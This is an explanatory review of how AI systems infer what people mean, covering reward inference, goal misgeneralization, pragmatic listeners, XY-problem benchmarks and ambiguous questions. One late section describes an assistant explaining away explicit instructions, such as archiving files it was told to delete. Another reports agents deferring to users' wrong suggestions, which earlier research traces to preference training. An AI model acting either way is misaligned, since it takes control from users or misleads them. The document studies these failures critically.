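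Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue in four steps that the rule fails here:

1. Any explanation that fits can be used to compute the behaviour. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
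2. Each explanation in the table takes only a few extra lines of code once you have the behaviour, so all three are about as short as possible.
3. Reversing a planner and a reward also takes only a few lines. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. A sensible explanation is longer than those in the table, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of this effect, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

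The first three steps assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right explanation takes a single character. The fourth is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and that researchers have long failed to find a simple method for separating aims from mistakes. In an appendix, they show that bad explanations still do well when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but would probably allow others that are no better.

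The appendix gives a more realistic example than a person who always does what they hate. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely pair. Calling is sensible in either case, although she wants to win in the first and lose in the second. Watching her play other hands would help, but interpreting those hands also requires assumptions about what she knows and how she thinks.

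In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from the perspective of someone building a useful system. He imagines unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The "easy" problem is to work out from this table, even approximately, what the person wants, and he considers it wide open. A system that predicts someone's behaviour perfectly can imitate them, including their mistakes, but to do better than they do, it has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard. If a person loses their invoices every spring, the system can't tell from the data alone whether they want to keep the invoices or lose them.

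More accurate prediction doesn't answer that question, since a system can predict both good and bad decisions accurately. Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another qualifies, but designing a city or running a company probably doesn't. Sorting a folder is closer to driving, at least as long as the person remembers what is in it.

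### How wrong the human model can be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. Skalse and Abate worked this out for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. A system that uses the Boltzmann model will still learn which plans are best if the person takes each possible action at least occasionally and the best one most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. If the system must also rank all the other plans correctly, it can be wrong only about β. A system that assumes perfect behaviour has no margin for error.

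Under these conditions, the system can still infer what someone wants if they archive most of the files they mean to and delete a few by accident. But if someone means to archive files and usually puts it off, the system would wrongly conclude that they want to leave the folder alone, because that is what they do most often.

An error in β can change how sure a system is without changing its best guess. In the earlier example, one archived file made it 88% likely that the person wanted copies. With a β of 0.5 instead of 1, the figure would be 73%. The system might reasonably act at 88% but ask a question at 73%.

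Errors about the discount factor, or about how the environment works, are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all plans the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated reward functions usually score about 0.5. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the usual models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

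In the archive example, this can happen if Φ is −1,000 instead of 10. Making the archive then gives a reward of −900, and deleting the originals afterwards gives 1,010. With γ at 0.9, archiving first is still worth 9, and the person still does it. With γ at 0.89, it is worth −1.1, and they would delete the files at once. But few people would suffer a loss of 900 each time they made an archive. The proof covers every possible reward function, including ones like this, and Skalse and Abate note that excluding some of them might avoid the problem. It is difficult to do this without also excluding the true reward function.

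Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove a bad result: when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the human model can lead to a very large error in the learned reward. However, their proof needs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happened to observe. They argue that this is unlikely in practice, and prove that under certain conditions

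average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

where *c* is a positive constant, and the error in the model is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. The main condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, but expect it to hold for many natural biases.

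The researchers tested the idea on simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance, and on ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of human behaviour more like these players, the estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

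These tests were fairly easy, because the system already knew all of the reward function except one number, which was the position of the landing pad or, in the simpler tests, the reward for reaching a goal. Skalse and Abate also object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have. And it measures error by the distance between the numbers that describe two rewards, though two rewards can be close by this measure and still lead to opposite plans.

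Much of the disagreement stems from how many reward functions, or possible aims, a system has to consider. A rough model of human behaviour is often enough to choose between a few ordinary aims, such as archiving and deleting, but even a very good model can't guarantee that the system will identify the right aim if it has to consider every possible one.

### Examples that fit two goals

The same ambiguity can arise even when developers know the right reward and train with it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, but in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program generally ran past it to the end. It still played skilfully, but it was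 heading for the coin's old position. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Success rates can hide the problem. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained program got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.5%. The small difference may just reflect the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, a program learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The goals "find yellow things" and "find lines" both fitted everything it had seen in training, including the rewards. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted.

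The solution in CoinRun was to add training examples in which the two goals lead to different actions. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for a program to find it anywhere in a level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare examples may not be enough. Suppose a program scores between 0 and 1 on each level, and the intended goal and a wrong goal disagree in 1% of levels. Pursuing the wrong goal then lowers the average score by at most 0.01. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, a program with the wrong goal can pass. They propose repeatedly selecting the levels where the program falls furthest short of the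 best possible score, so that a program with the wrong goal would meet more and more levels that expose it. In their tests, programs trained with existing methods of this kind pursued the wrong goal less often than programs trained the standard way, though they still did so sometimes.

The remedy assumes that developers can create the revealing cases and know the right answer in each. They can do both for a game about coins. With someone's project folder, a developer could easily invent a case that includes a three-year-old signed contract, but only the owner could say what should happen to the contract.

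The early experiments used small programs trained from scratch, and more recent work has used similar settings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 programs to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then offered each program pairs of objects, many of them new to it. The choices were surprisingly orderly. A single score for each object, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, correctly predicted which of two objects a program would choose more often for 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores.

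In these programs, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with their line and gem. The training examples didn't determine which feature to pursue in either study, so the preference had to come from something else, such as the network's design or the particular objects. Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and that reversing the stages could change what a program ended up pursuing. Developers also train language models in stages, but results from a maze are not enough reason to assume that those models follow the same patterns.

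People who use language models often put examples in the request itself. Suppose someone writes that `budget_2019_draft` and `notes_2018_draft` should be deleted and `report_2026` kept. They may want to delete old files or to delete drafts. If the old-files rule seems 70% likely at the start, it is still 70% likely after these examples, or after three hundred more like them, because both rules predict them equally well. The person's choice about `contract_2019`, which is old but not a draft, would be far more informative. If they keep it, and people follow their own rule 95% of the time, the probability that they meant drafts rises from 30% to 89%. Without such an example, the system's decision about that file depends entirely on its initial probabilities.

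### What ordinary assumptions can settle

People work out each other's aims all the time, and their conclusions often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and which ways of pursuing them are sensible. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them, and they hope a small number will be enough.

Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study that tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. They also cite a more encouraging study from 2021, which found that if a system knows what kind of irrationality a person is prone to, it can sometimes learn more from them than from someone who acts perfectly, because the person's mistakes can reveal what they were trying to do.

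Language models may pick up many of these assumptions from text, since people often write about what others wanted and what mistakes they made. Mindermann and Armstrong's argument still applies, because writing is also behaviour and a sufficiently contrived explanation could fit it too. But a system should be able to reject the explanation that someone archives files because they hate archives if it makes the modest assumption that people's accounts of themselves and each other are mostly right.

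Knowledge of people in general is less help in choosing between ordinary aims, such as the three readings of "clear out the old files". It can give a system reasonable starting probabilities, but it can't show which aim this user has in mind. Assumptions about why people act as they do also vary between groups. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so a system that relies on one group's assumptions may misread the other.

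Watching the user for longer doesn't always help either. If their disk has always been full, years of deletions won't show whether they wanted the files gone or just had no room to keep them. The system would learn more from one remark about wishing they had a bigger disk than from another year of deletions.

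## Reading an instruction as evidence of what was meant

People choose words for someone else to understand, unlike actions they take for their own reasons, such as deleting files. A listener can therefore learn from why the speaker chose those words over others, as well as from what the words mean.

### What the speaker could have said instead

In his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation normally expect each other to cooperate. He sorted these expectations into four groups of maxims: speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear and brief. Listeners use the maxims to fill in what a speaker left unsaid. If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", her listener concludes that some are left. Her words would still be true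 if she had eaten them all, but then the listener would expect her to say "all", which is more informative and just as short.

The rational speech act model turns this reasoning into a calculation. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, describe it in three steps. Here *w* is a possible state of the world, *u* is something the speaker could say, and ∝ means "in proportion to":

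1. A literal listener only rules out what the words make false. L₀(w | u) ∝ 1 if *u* is true of *w*, and 0 if it isn't.
2. A speaker favours words that would lead this literal listener to the truth. S(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)^β, where a higher β means a more careful choice of words.
3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the words to what the speaker must have had in mind. L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w), where P(w) is how likely *w* seemed beforehand.

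Suppose Alice ate either only some of the cookies or all of them, and a listener considers both equally likely. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each a probability of 50%, while one who hears "all" is certain that she ate them all. If Alice ate them all and β is 1, she therefore says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third of the time. If she ate only some, she can truthfully say only "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore puts the chance that she ate them all at (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. If β is 3, that chance is 10%.

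The third step works the same way when the unknown is an intention. In the table, a user asks an assistant to "clear out the old files in my project folder".

| What the person meant | Probability before the request | Chance they would use these words | Product | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only temporary files | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Archive everything over a year old | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
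| Delete everything over a year old | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Following Bayes' rule, we divide each product by their sum, 0.40, to get the last column. The chances in the third column don't need to add up to 1, because each describes a different person. Someone who wanted only the temporary files gone could easily have written "temporary files" or "cache", so they would rarely have used these words. "Clear out" is a much better fit for someone who wants everything old deleted.

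The request makes full deletion the most likely reading, although it seemed the least likely beforehand. The probability that the person meant full deletion is still below 50%, so the assistant also has to decide whether that is high enough to act on.

### When the speaker chose words less carefully

The result depends on the third column, which describes how this person talks. Suppose they type whatever comes to mind, and would have used these words 40% of the time regardless of what they wanted. The request then gives no information about which reading they meant, and the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The assistant in the table would have settled on deletion because it mistook the person's wording for a deliberate choice.

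An assistant that isn't sure which kind of speaker it has can average the probabilities for the two kinds. If both kinds are equally likely, the probabilities of these words under the three readings become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.65, and the assistant's beliefs in those readings become 0.375, 0.30 and 0.325. Deleting only the temporary files is again the most likely reading, by a small margin.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies the same problem with actions instead of words. A literal person does what they want, while a pedagogic person acts to teach an observer what they want. Suppose a robot needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass. When grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

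If the robot thought both rules equally likely and sees someone on the pavement, it should put the chance that grass is allowed at one-third if the person is literal and at zero if the person is pedagogic. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, on little evidence. With the opposite mistake, it learns less than it could have but still treats both rules as possible.

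Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake is never the better one to make. Their result covers any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff:

teaching person, robot expects teaching ≥ teaching person, robot expects none ≥ literal person, robot expects none ≥ literal person, robot expects teaching

The proof consists of three inequalities. The first and last hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The middle one rests on the assumption that a person who tries to teach the literal robot does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't. The proof gives no minimum size for the differences, so in some tasks the choice might hardly matter.

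They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so a robot had eight possible sets of rules to choose between. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, robots did worse when they wrongly expected people to teach than when they wrongly expected them not to. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected no teaching did slightly better than the one that expected it, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

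One reason may be that people differ. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group, and the rest behaved more like people with no audience. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90% accuracy, while the other robot's accuracy barely changed. But 90% would still have beaten the other robot, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

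A more accurate model of the speaker doesn't always help a system infer the speaker's aim. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small numerical example, adapted here to files. Of nine people, three want an archive, and two of them say "back up" while one says "clear out". The other six want deletion, and two of them say "clear out" while four say "wipe". Model A has these rates exactly right, so it expects each group to say "clear out" one-third of the time. If the system assumes that both aims are equally common, it will give each a probability of 50% when it hears "clear out". Model B wrongly expects people who want deletion to say "clear out" two-thirds of the time. It predicts people's words less well, but under the same assumption it gives deletion a probability of 67%, which is correct because two of the three people who said "clear out" wanted deletion.

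Model B does better only because its error offsets a second one, the system's assumption of an even split when six of the nine people wanted deletion. With the correct starting probabilities, Model A would also give 67%. A developer who improves a system's model of how people talk without changing its assumptions about what they want could therefore make its guesses worse.

### Objectives written with particular settings in mind

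Developers sometimes state what they want as a reward function, and a system can treat this as evidence of what they meant too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compares the designer of a reward to a speaker choosing words. The designer picks a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they have thought of, and the system has to work out what they wanted.

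In one example, an engineer called Alice is building a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only dirt, grass and targets, and tests it on a map that contains only those. Later the robot meets lava, which her reward function does not cover. A robot that treats the function as a complete description of what she wants may drive straight through the lava.

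For a stated reward *s* and a true reward *t*, the method assumes that

P(s | t) = exp(βV(s, t)) / (the sum of exp(βV(s′, t)) over every reward s′ the designer could have stated)

V(s, t) is how well the robot would behave in the designer's test settings, judged by *t*, if it pursued *s*. This is the same Boltzmann-rational model as before, but the action is now writing down a reward. Bayes' rule then gives P(t | s) ∝ P(s | t) × P(t).

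Suppose Alice could have written a reward that penalizes grass or one that ignores it, and she wrote the first. If the reward that matches her wishes is worth 2 more to her on the test map, the calculation is the same as for the single archived file, and a robot that thought both aims equally likely is now 88% sure that she wants it to avoid grass. But if the map has no lava, her view of lava doesn't affect any result there. She is equally likely to write this reward whether she thinks lava is harmless or disastrous, so the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

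The robot also has to account for its uncertainty when it plans. If it estimates that lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, the average is zero, and a planner that uses averages will cross the lava whenever that saves a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot draw a sample of rewards it considered possible and judge each step of a route by the worst of them. This reliably kept the robot off the lava in simple simulated maps where it could recognize each type of ground. It also helped in a harder version, where the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no category for lava. In that version, it worked less well if Alice's reward depended on a program that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, since the program could misclassify lava as a target.

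The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expected that it would be better to use such a belief to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also fails if the true reward isn't among those the robot considers, and it requires the system to know which settings the designer had in mind.

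The last condition is often easy to meet with files. Suppose someone wrote a standing rule, "delete anything nobody has opened for a year", when the folder held only program logs. The rule is strong evidence of what they want done with logs, but almost no evidence of what they want done with a signed contract that arrived six months later, because they would have written the same rule whether or not they wanted to keep contracts.

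### Commands and descriptions

A person can also help by choosing a different kind of sentence. "Delete `budget_2019_draft`" names an action, whereas "I don't need drafts once the final version is out" describes what the person cares about. Sumers and colleagues worked out which is more useful, and the answer depends on how many decisions the system will make before it hears from the person again. They call this number the horizon, *H*. A helpful speaker picks the words with the highest value of

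(1/H) × reward from the current decision + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from later decisions

Suppose the command scores 1 on the current file, because it settles that file completely, but only 0.2 on a typical later file. The description scores 0.8 on the current file, since the assistant might misapply it, and 0.7 on a later one. With a single file, the command is better, by 1 to 0.8. With two files, the description is better, averaging 0.75 per file to the command's 0.6, and its lead grows with every further file.

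The researchers tested this by having people play a guide who advised tourists on which mushrooms to pick. The mushrooms' colours and patterns determined their value, and each tourist would visit either one patch or several. After excluding people who failed comprehension and attention checks, the researchers had 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 participants. Nearly everyone used both commands and descriptions, but participants favoured commands for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for those who would visit more.

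The form of a sentence also shows the speaker's horizon, meaning how far ahead they were thinking. A command suggests they had only the current decision in mind, so the listener should be slow to generalize from it. Sumers and colleagues built a simulated listener that inferred the speaker's horizon and aims together. On later choices it earned an average reward of 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the words literally. Listeners that assumed the same horizon for every speaker did worse than the one that inferred it.

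Sumers and colleagues' finding looks like the opposite of Milli and Dragan's because the two studies use "literal" differently. Milli and Dragan's literal robot inferred a goal from what the person did. Sumers and colleagues' literal listener carried out a command but learned nothing from it about what the speaker valued, which is why most of the benefit of pragmatic listening came from commands. Both results show that assuming too much about how a speaker communicates is risky. The mushroom study was simpler than ordinary conversation, because participants picked a single sentence from drop-down menus and the listener knew exactly what each one meant.

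### Requests that rest on a mistake

So far the speaker has known how to get what they want. Programmers on help forums use the term "XY problem" for cases where a person wants X, wrongly decides that Y is the way to get it, and asks only about Y. For example, someone whose vacuum cleaner has lost suction might ask which more powerful model to buy, when the cause is a blocked hose.

*XYBench*, released in November 2026 by the research institute Ai2 with university and industry partners, tests how language models handle 8,115 such questions. Of these, 1,741 come from the question-and-answer sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, and the researchers collected 102 more by hand. A language model wrote the remaining 6,272 from WikiHow guides. For each one, it picked a step that a beginner might get wrong and wrote a question that someone making that mistake would ask. The researchers recorded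 the stated request and the underlying goal for each question, and dropped questions where answering the stated request would have been enough.

The test scores whether each reply contains a solution to the request and to the goal, which of the two it concentrates on, and whether it steers the user away from the mistaken approach. On the Stack Overflow questions, the five models included a solution to the underlying goal in 59–71% of replies, and 67% of the top human answers did too. But the models made the goal the main subject in only 35–41% of replies, compared with 55% of the human answers. A typical weak reply would spend several paragraphs on powerful vacuum cleaners and mention the hose near the end.

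The models apparently recognized the better answer more often than they wrote it. According to PyTorchKR's *XYBench* (2026), a summary of the paper on a Korean developers' forum, they picked the reply that focused on the goal 71–84% of the time when given two choices. When the prompt also asked them to correct misconceptions, they identified the mistake more often on Stack Overflow, by 10 to 22 percentage points, but what their replies focused on changed little.

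The comparison with people needs some caution. The Stack Overflow questions all had an answer or comment that mentioned the XY problem, and the researchers used the highest-scored human answers to decide what the underlying goal was, so those answers were bound to do fairly well. The score for what a reply concentrates on is also the least reliable of the three, because human reviewers agreed with the automated judge only 74–80% of the time. The WikiHow labels are rougher, too. PyTorchKR reports that human checkers found every label correct for only 68.5% of the WikiHow questions they sampled, compared with 84% of the Stack Overflow ones.

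A user's mistaken idea can mislead a system even if the user also states the real goal. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took six existing tests, most of them for AI agents that carry out tasks such as fixing software. It kept each task's original instructions, which described everything the agent had to achieve, and added a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "I think the issue is in" followed by the wrong file.

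Performance fell with the bad advice in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and test. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did slightly better with the advice on one software test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, with its success rate on a set of command-line tasks falling from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the hardest to mislead, and fell from 67.9% to 61.7% on the same test. Telling the agents to watch for XY problems helped only partly.

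These agents had plenty of evidence about the goal, but they gave too much weight to one piece of it, the user's opinion about the cause. They could often have checked that opinion by looking at the files. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that traces this tendency to preference training, which can reward a system for agreeing with the user. A user's suggestion should usually count as good evidence of what they want, but weaker evidence of what will work.

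### Requirements nobody mentioned

Even a request with no mistakes leaves things out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models supply the missing parts without being asked. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt included ten of its task's requirements and left out the other ten. A model counted as having guessed an unstated requirement if its responses met that requirement at least 98% of the time.

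Models did this in 41.1% of cases. They inferred 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a short summary, but only 22.9% of requirements that apply in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. "Keep signed contracts" is of the second kind because it matters only if the folder contains one. The three models in this test included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are well behind current ones, and the stronger models inferred more. The gap between the two kinds of requirement will probably last longer than the exact percentages. Nearly everyone likes a clear summary, so training can make models include one by default, but a system has to detect the contract before it can infer the exception.

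A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may also stop doing so after an update. When a developer moved from one model version to the next, performance was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% on unstated requirements as on stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce easy-to-skim answers to the same prompts.

Writing down every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem either. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, the models followed each one less reliably, and performance fell by as much as 19%. They got better results from a program that searched for the requirements worth stating and left out those the model already met. Such a search suits a company that uses the same prompt thousands of times, but someone tidying a folder once won't test their wording, so the result depends more on what the assistant can infer.

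### Neither too literally nor too freely

AI developers publish rules on how much their models should infer from an instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to follow explicit instructions and address what they reasonably imply, without overstepping. If the user's aim is unclear, the assistant should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. When it acts for someone whose aims are unclear, it should err on the side of caution and limit consequences that can't be undone.

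In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to look for the most plausible reading of a request, and gives examples of reading too literally and too freely. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too free. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask what the user means. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can raise its concerns but should then fix it the user's way.

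In the folder example, the two sets of rules would probably lead to similar behaviour. Full deletion is the most plausible reading at 45%, but two other readings are also serious, so the request is ambiguous and Anthropic's rule favours asking the user. OpenAI's rule favours either asking or removing only the temporary files, which would be easiest to replace. Anthropic puts more weight on finding the right reading, while OpenAI puts more on limiting the damage from a wrong one. Neither company says how unlikely the other readings must be before the model should act without asking.

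Any system that infers the aim behind a request could end up overriding the request. A programmer may know that a parser is the proper tool for reading an XML file and still want a quick search pattern, because the file is 20 lines long and they will use it once. A lecture on parsers would waste their time. It would be worse if the person with the folder wrote "delete everything over a year old" and the assistant made an archive because it decided they really wanted one. If the assistant can explain away any instruction as a clumsy expression of something deeper, the person has lost their main way of controlling it. XYBench can't detect this fault because its designers removed the questions where a direct answer was enough, so a system that second-guessed every request could do well on it.

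Clear words are strong evidence, so treating words as evidence does not have to lead to overriding people. Suppose the person writes "delete everything over a year old, including the contract, and don't keep copies". Someone who wanted that might use those words half the time, while someone who wanted either of the other outcomes would use them perhaps once in a thousand requests. Starting from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of full deletion rises to more than 99%, so the assistant should do as it was told. But the result depends on the starting probabilities. If an assistant was so sure it knew the person that it gave full deletion a probability of 0.001, it would still put it at only 33% after reading that sentence. The risk of overriding people therefore comes mostly from overconfidence about them, and a system can reduce it by never treating an ordinary intention as nearly impossible.

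Another reply is that a system can mention a deeper goal without acting on it. In XYBench, a good response answers the stated request, explains why it may not work, and solves the underlying problem. The programmer with the short XML file could get the search pattern along with one sentence about parsers. This works well for advice, where the user can ignore the part they don't need, but less well for actions, since an assistant can't both delete the only copy of a file and keep it.

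Neither reply deals with a person who means exactly what they wrote but has forgotten the fourteen-month-old dataset that exists nowhere else. Their wording won't show that they need it, so the assistant's reason to hesitate has to come from other evidence, such as a script in the same folder that still reads the dataset every week. The assistant then has good reason to mention the script before deleting anything. If the person answers that they know about it and want the dataset deleted, that answer is the best evidence the assistant has of their intention.

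## Questions whose expected answer is uncertain

A system that only answers questions can face the same uncertainty as one that moves files. It may have several true answers but be uncertain which one the person wants.

The expected answer can be uncertain for three common reasons. The question may have several readings, as with "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The person may want a certain precision or follow a convention they haven't mentioned, such as leaving out bonus episodes when counting the episodes in a season. Or they may expect an answer that is false as far as the system can tell, as when someone writes, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, isn't it?" Knowing more about the person helps in the first two cases. In the third, the question may already make clear what answer the person expects, but that answer is false.

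### Questions with several readings

Designers of question-answering tests used to assume that each question had one right answer. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) checked this assumption in *AmbigQA*, using questions people had typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions and wrote a more specific question for each answer. More than half of the questions had several answers when two annotators and a reviewer worked on each one. The figure was 47% when one annotator worked alone, presumably because one person misses some readings.

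Many of these ambiguities become apparent only when someone looks up the answer. The question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. A person who doesn't know there are two dates can't say which one they want, so asking people to write more careful questions would not solve the problem.

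*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous questions into six kinds, plus a category for anything left over. A question can belong to more than one.

| Kind | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several people or things with the same name | "Who is Ben Stone?" |
| Version | Which form of a single work | "Who played Annie?" |
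| Scope | The level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" |
| Semantic | Which meaning of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (a translation of the phrase, or the flower that Spanish speakers associate with the dead) |
| Locale | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" |

The number of answers a system has to choose between also depends on what it knows. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a small model may know only one of them. They propose that a model should ask which film the person means if it knows both answers, answer if it knows only one, and decline if it knows neither.

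To find out which answers a model knows, the researchers have it list every plausible answer and write a more specific question for each. The model then answers each new question several times. If it reliably answers "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?" with Scarlett Johansson, that answer stays on the list. This tends to remove invented answers, but not mistakes the model makes consistently. Larger models need the check less. When asked once for all the plausible answers, GPT-5.5 scored 68 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and extra answers, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 23.

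The rule fits what the model can answer better than what the person needs. If someone means the 1967 film and the model can name only the 2016 cast, the person gets the wrong name and no hint that another film exists. The model may still have learned that there was an earlier film, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out readings a model can recognize but not answer. If the reply named the film, the person could at least see the mismatch.

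### Recognizing ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 of the AmbigQA questions, 575 of which the annotators had marked as ambiguous. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models correctly labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when they were simply given the questions, most of the models answered more than 95% of the time. The two Claude models asked for clarification most often, with Claude 3.5 Haiku the highest at only 4.9% of ambiguous questions.

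Su and Cardie conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous and don't show it. Their evidence that models don't show it is stronger than their evidence that models know. GPT-4o labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 70% and 68%, so its labels carried almost no information. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about clear questions slightly more often than about ambiguous ones. Some of the "clear" questions may be ambiguous, since Tang and colleagues found the dataset's answer lists incomplete often enough to compile a corrected set of 100 questions. But such errors are unlikely to explain all the false alarms.

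Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made them ask for clarification even less often, though the passages should have made other readings easier to find. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about ambiguous questions half as often, and GPT-4o labelled only 62% of them as ambiguous, down from 80%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat a supporting passage as a sign that the question has an answer. If so, an assistant that searches the web before answering may become more confident that the Annie it finds is the one the user meant.

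All ten models are now old. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a newer test, a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model must pick it out of 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%, with GPT-5.5 in between. The two newer models asked more often than GPT-4.1, but still seldom given how often they picked the wrong piece.

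In the puzzle, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% as instructions went from very detailed to vague, and the models reported more uncertainty when asked. Adding similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the reported uncertainty. The models' reported uncertainty thus responded more to vague wording than to similar pieces. "Who played Annie?" is hard for the same reason, because its wording isn't vague but more than one answer could fit.

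### The precision or convention a person expects

Some questions have two right answers even when people agree on what the question is about. Min and colleagues include one that asks how many episodes are in the second season of *Seven Deadly Sins*. The answer is 25, or 26 with a bonus episode released on video. Another asks who sings "What a Beautiful Name". The answer could be the group Hillsong Live or Brooke Ligertwood, who sings lead on the song.

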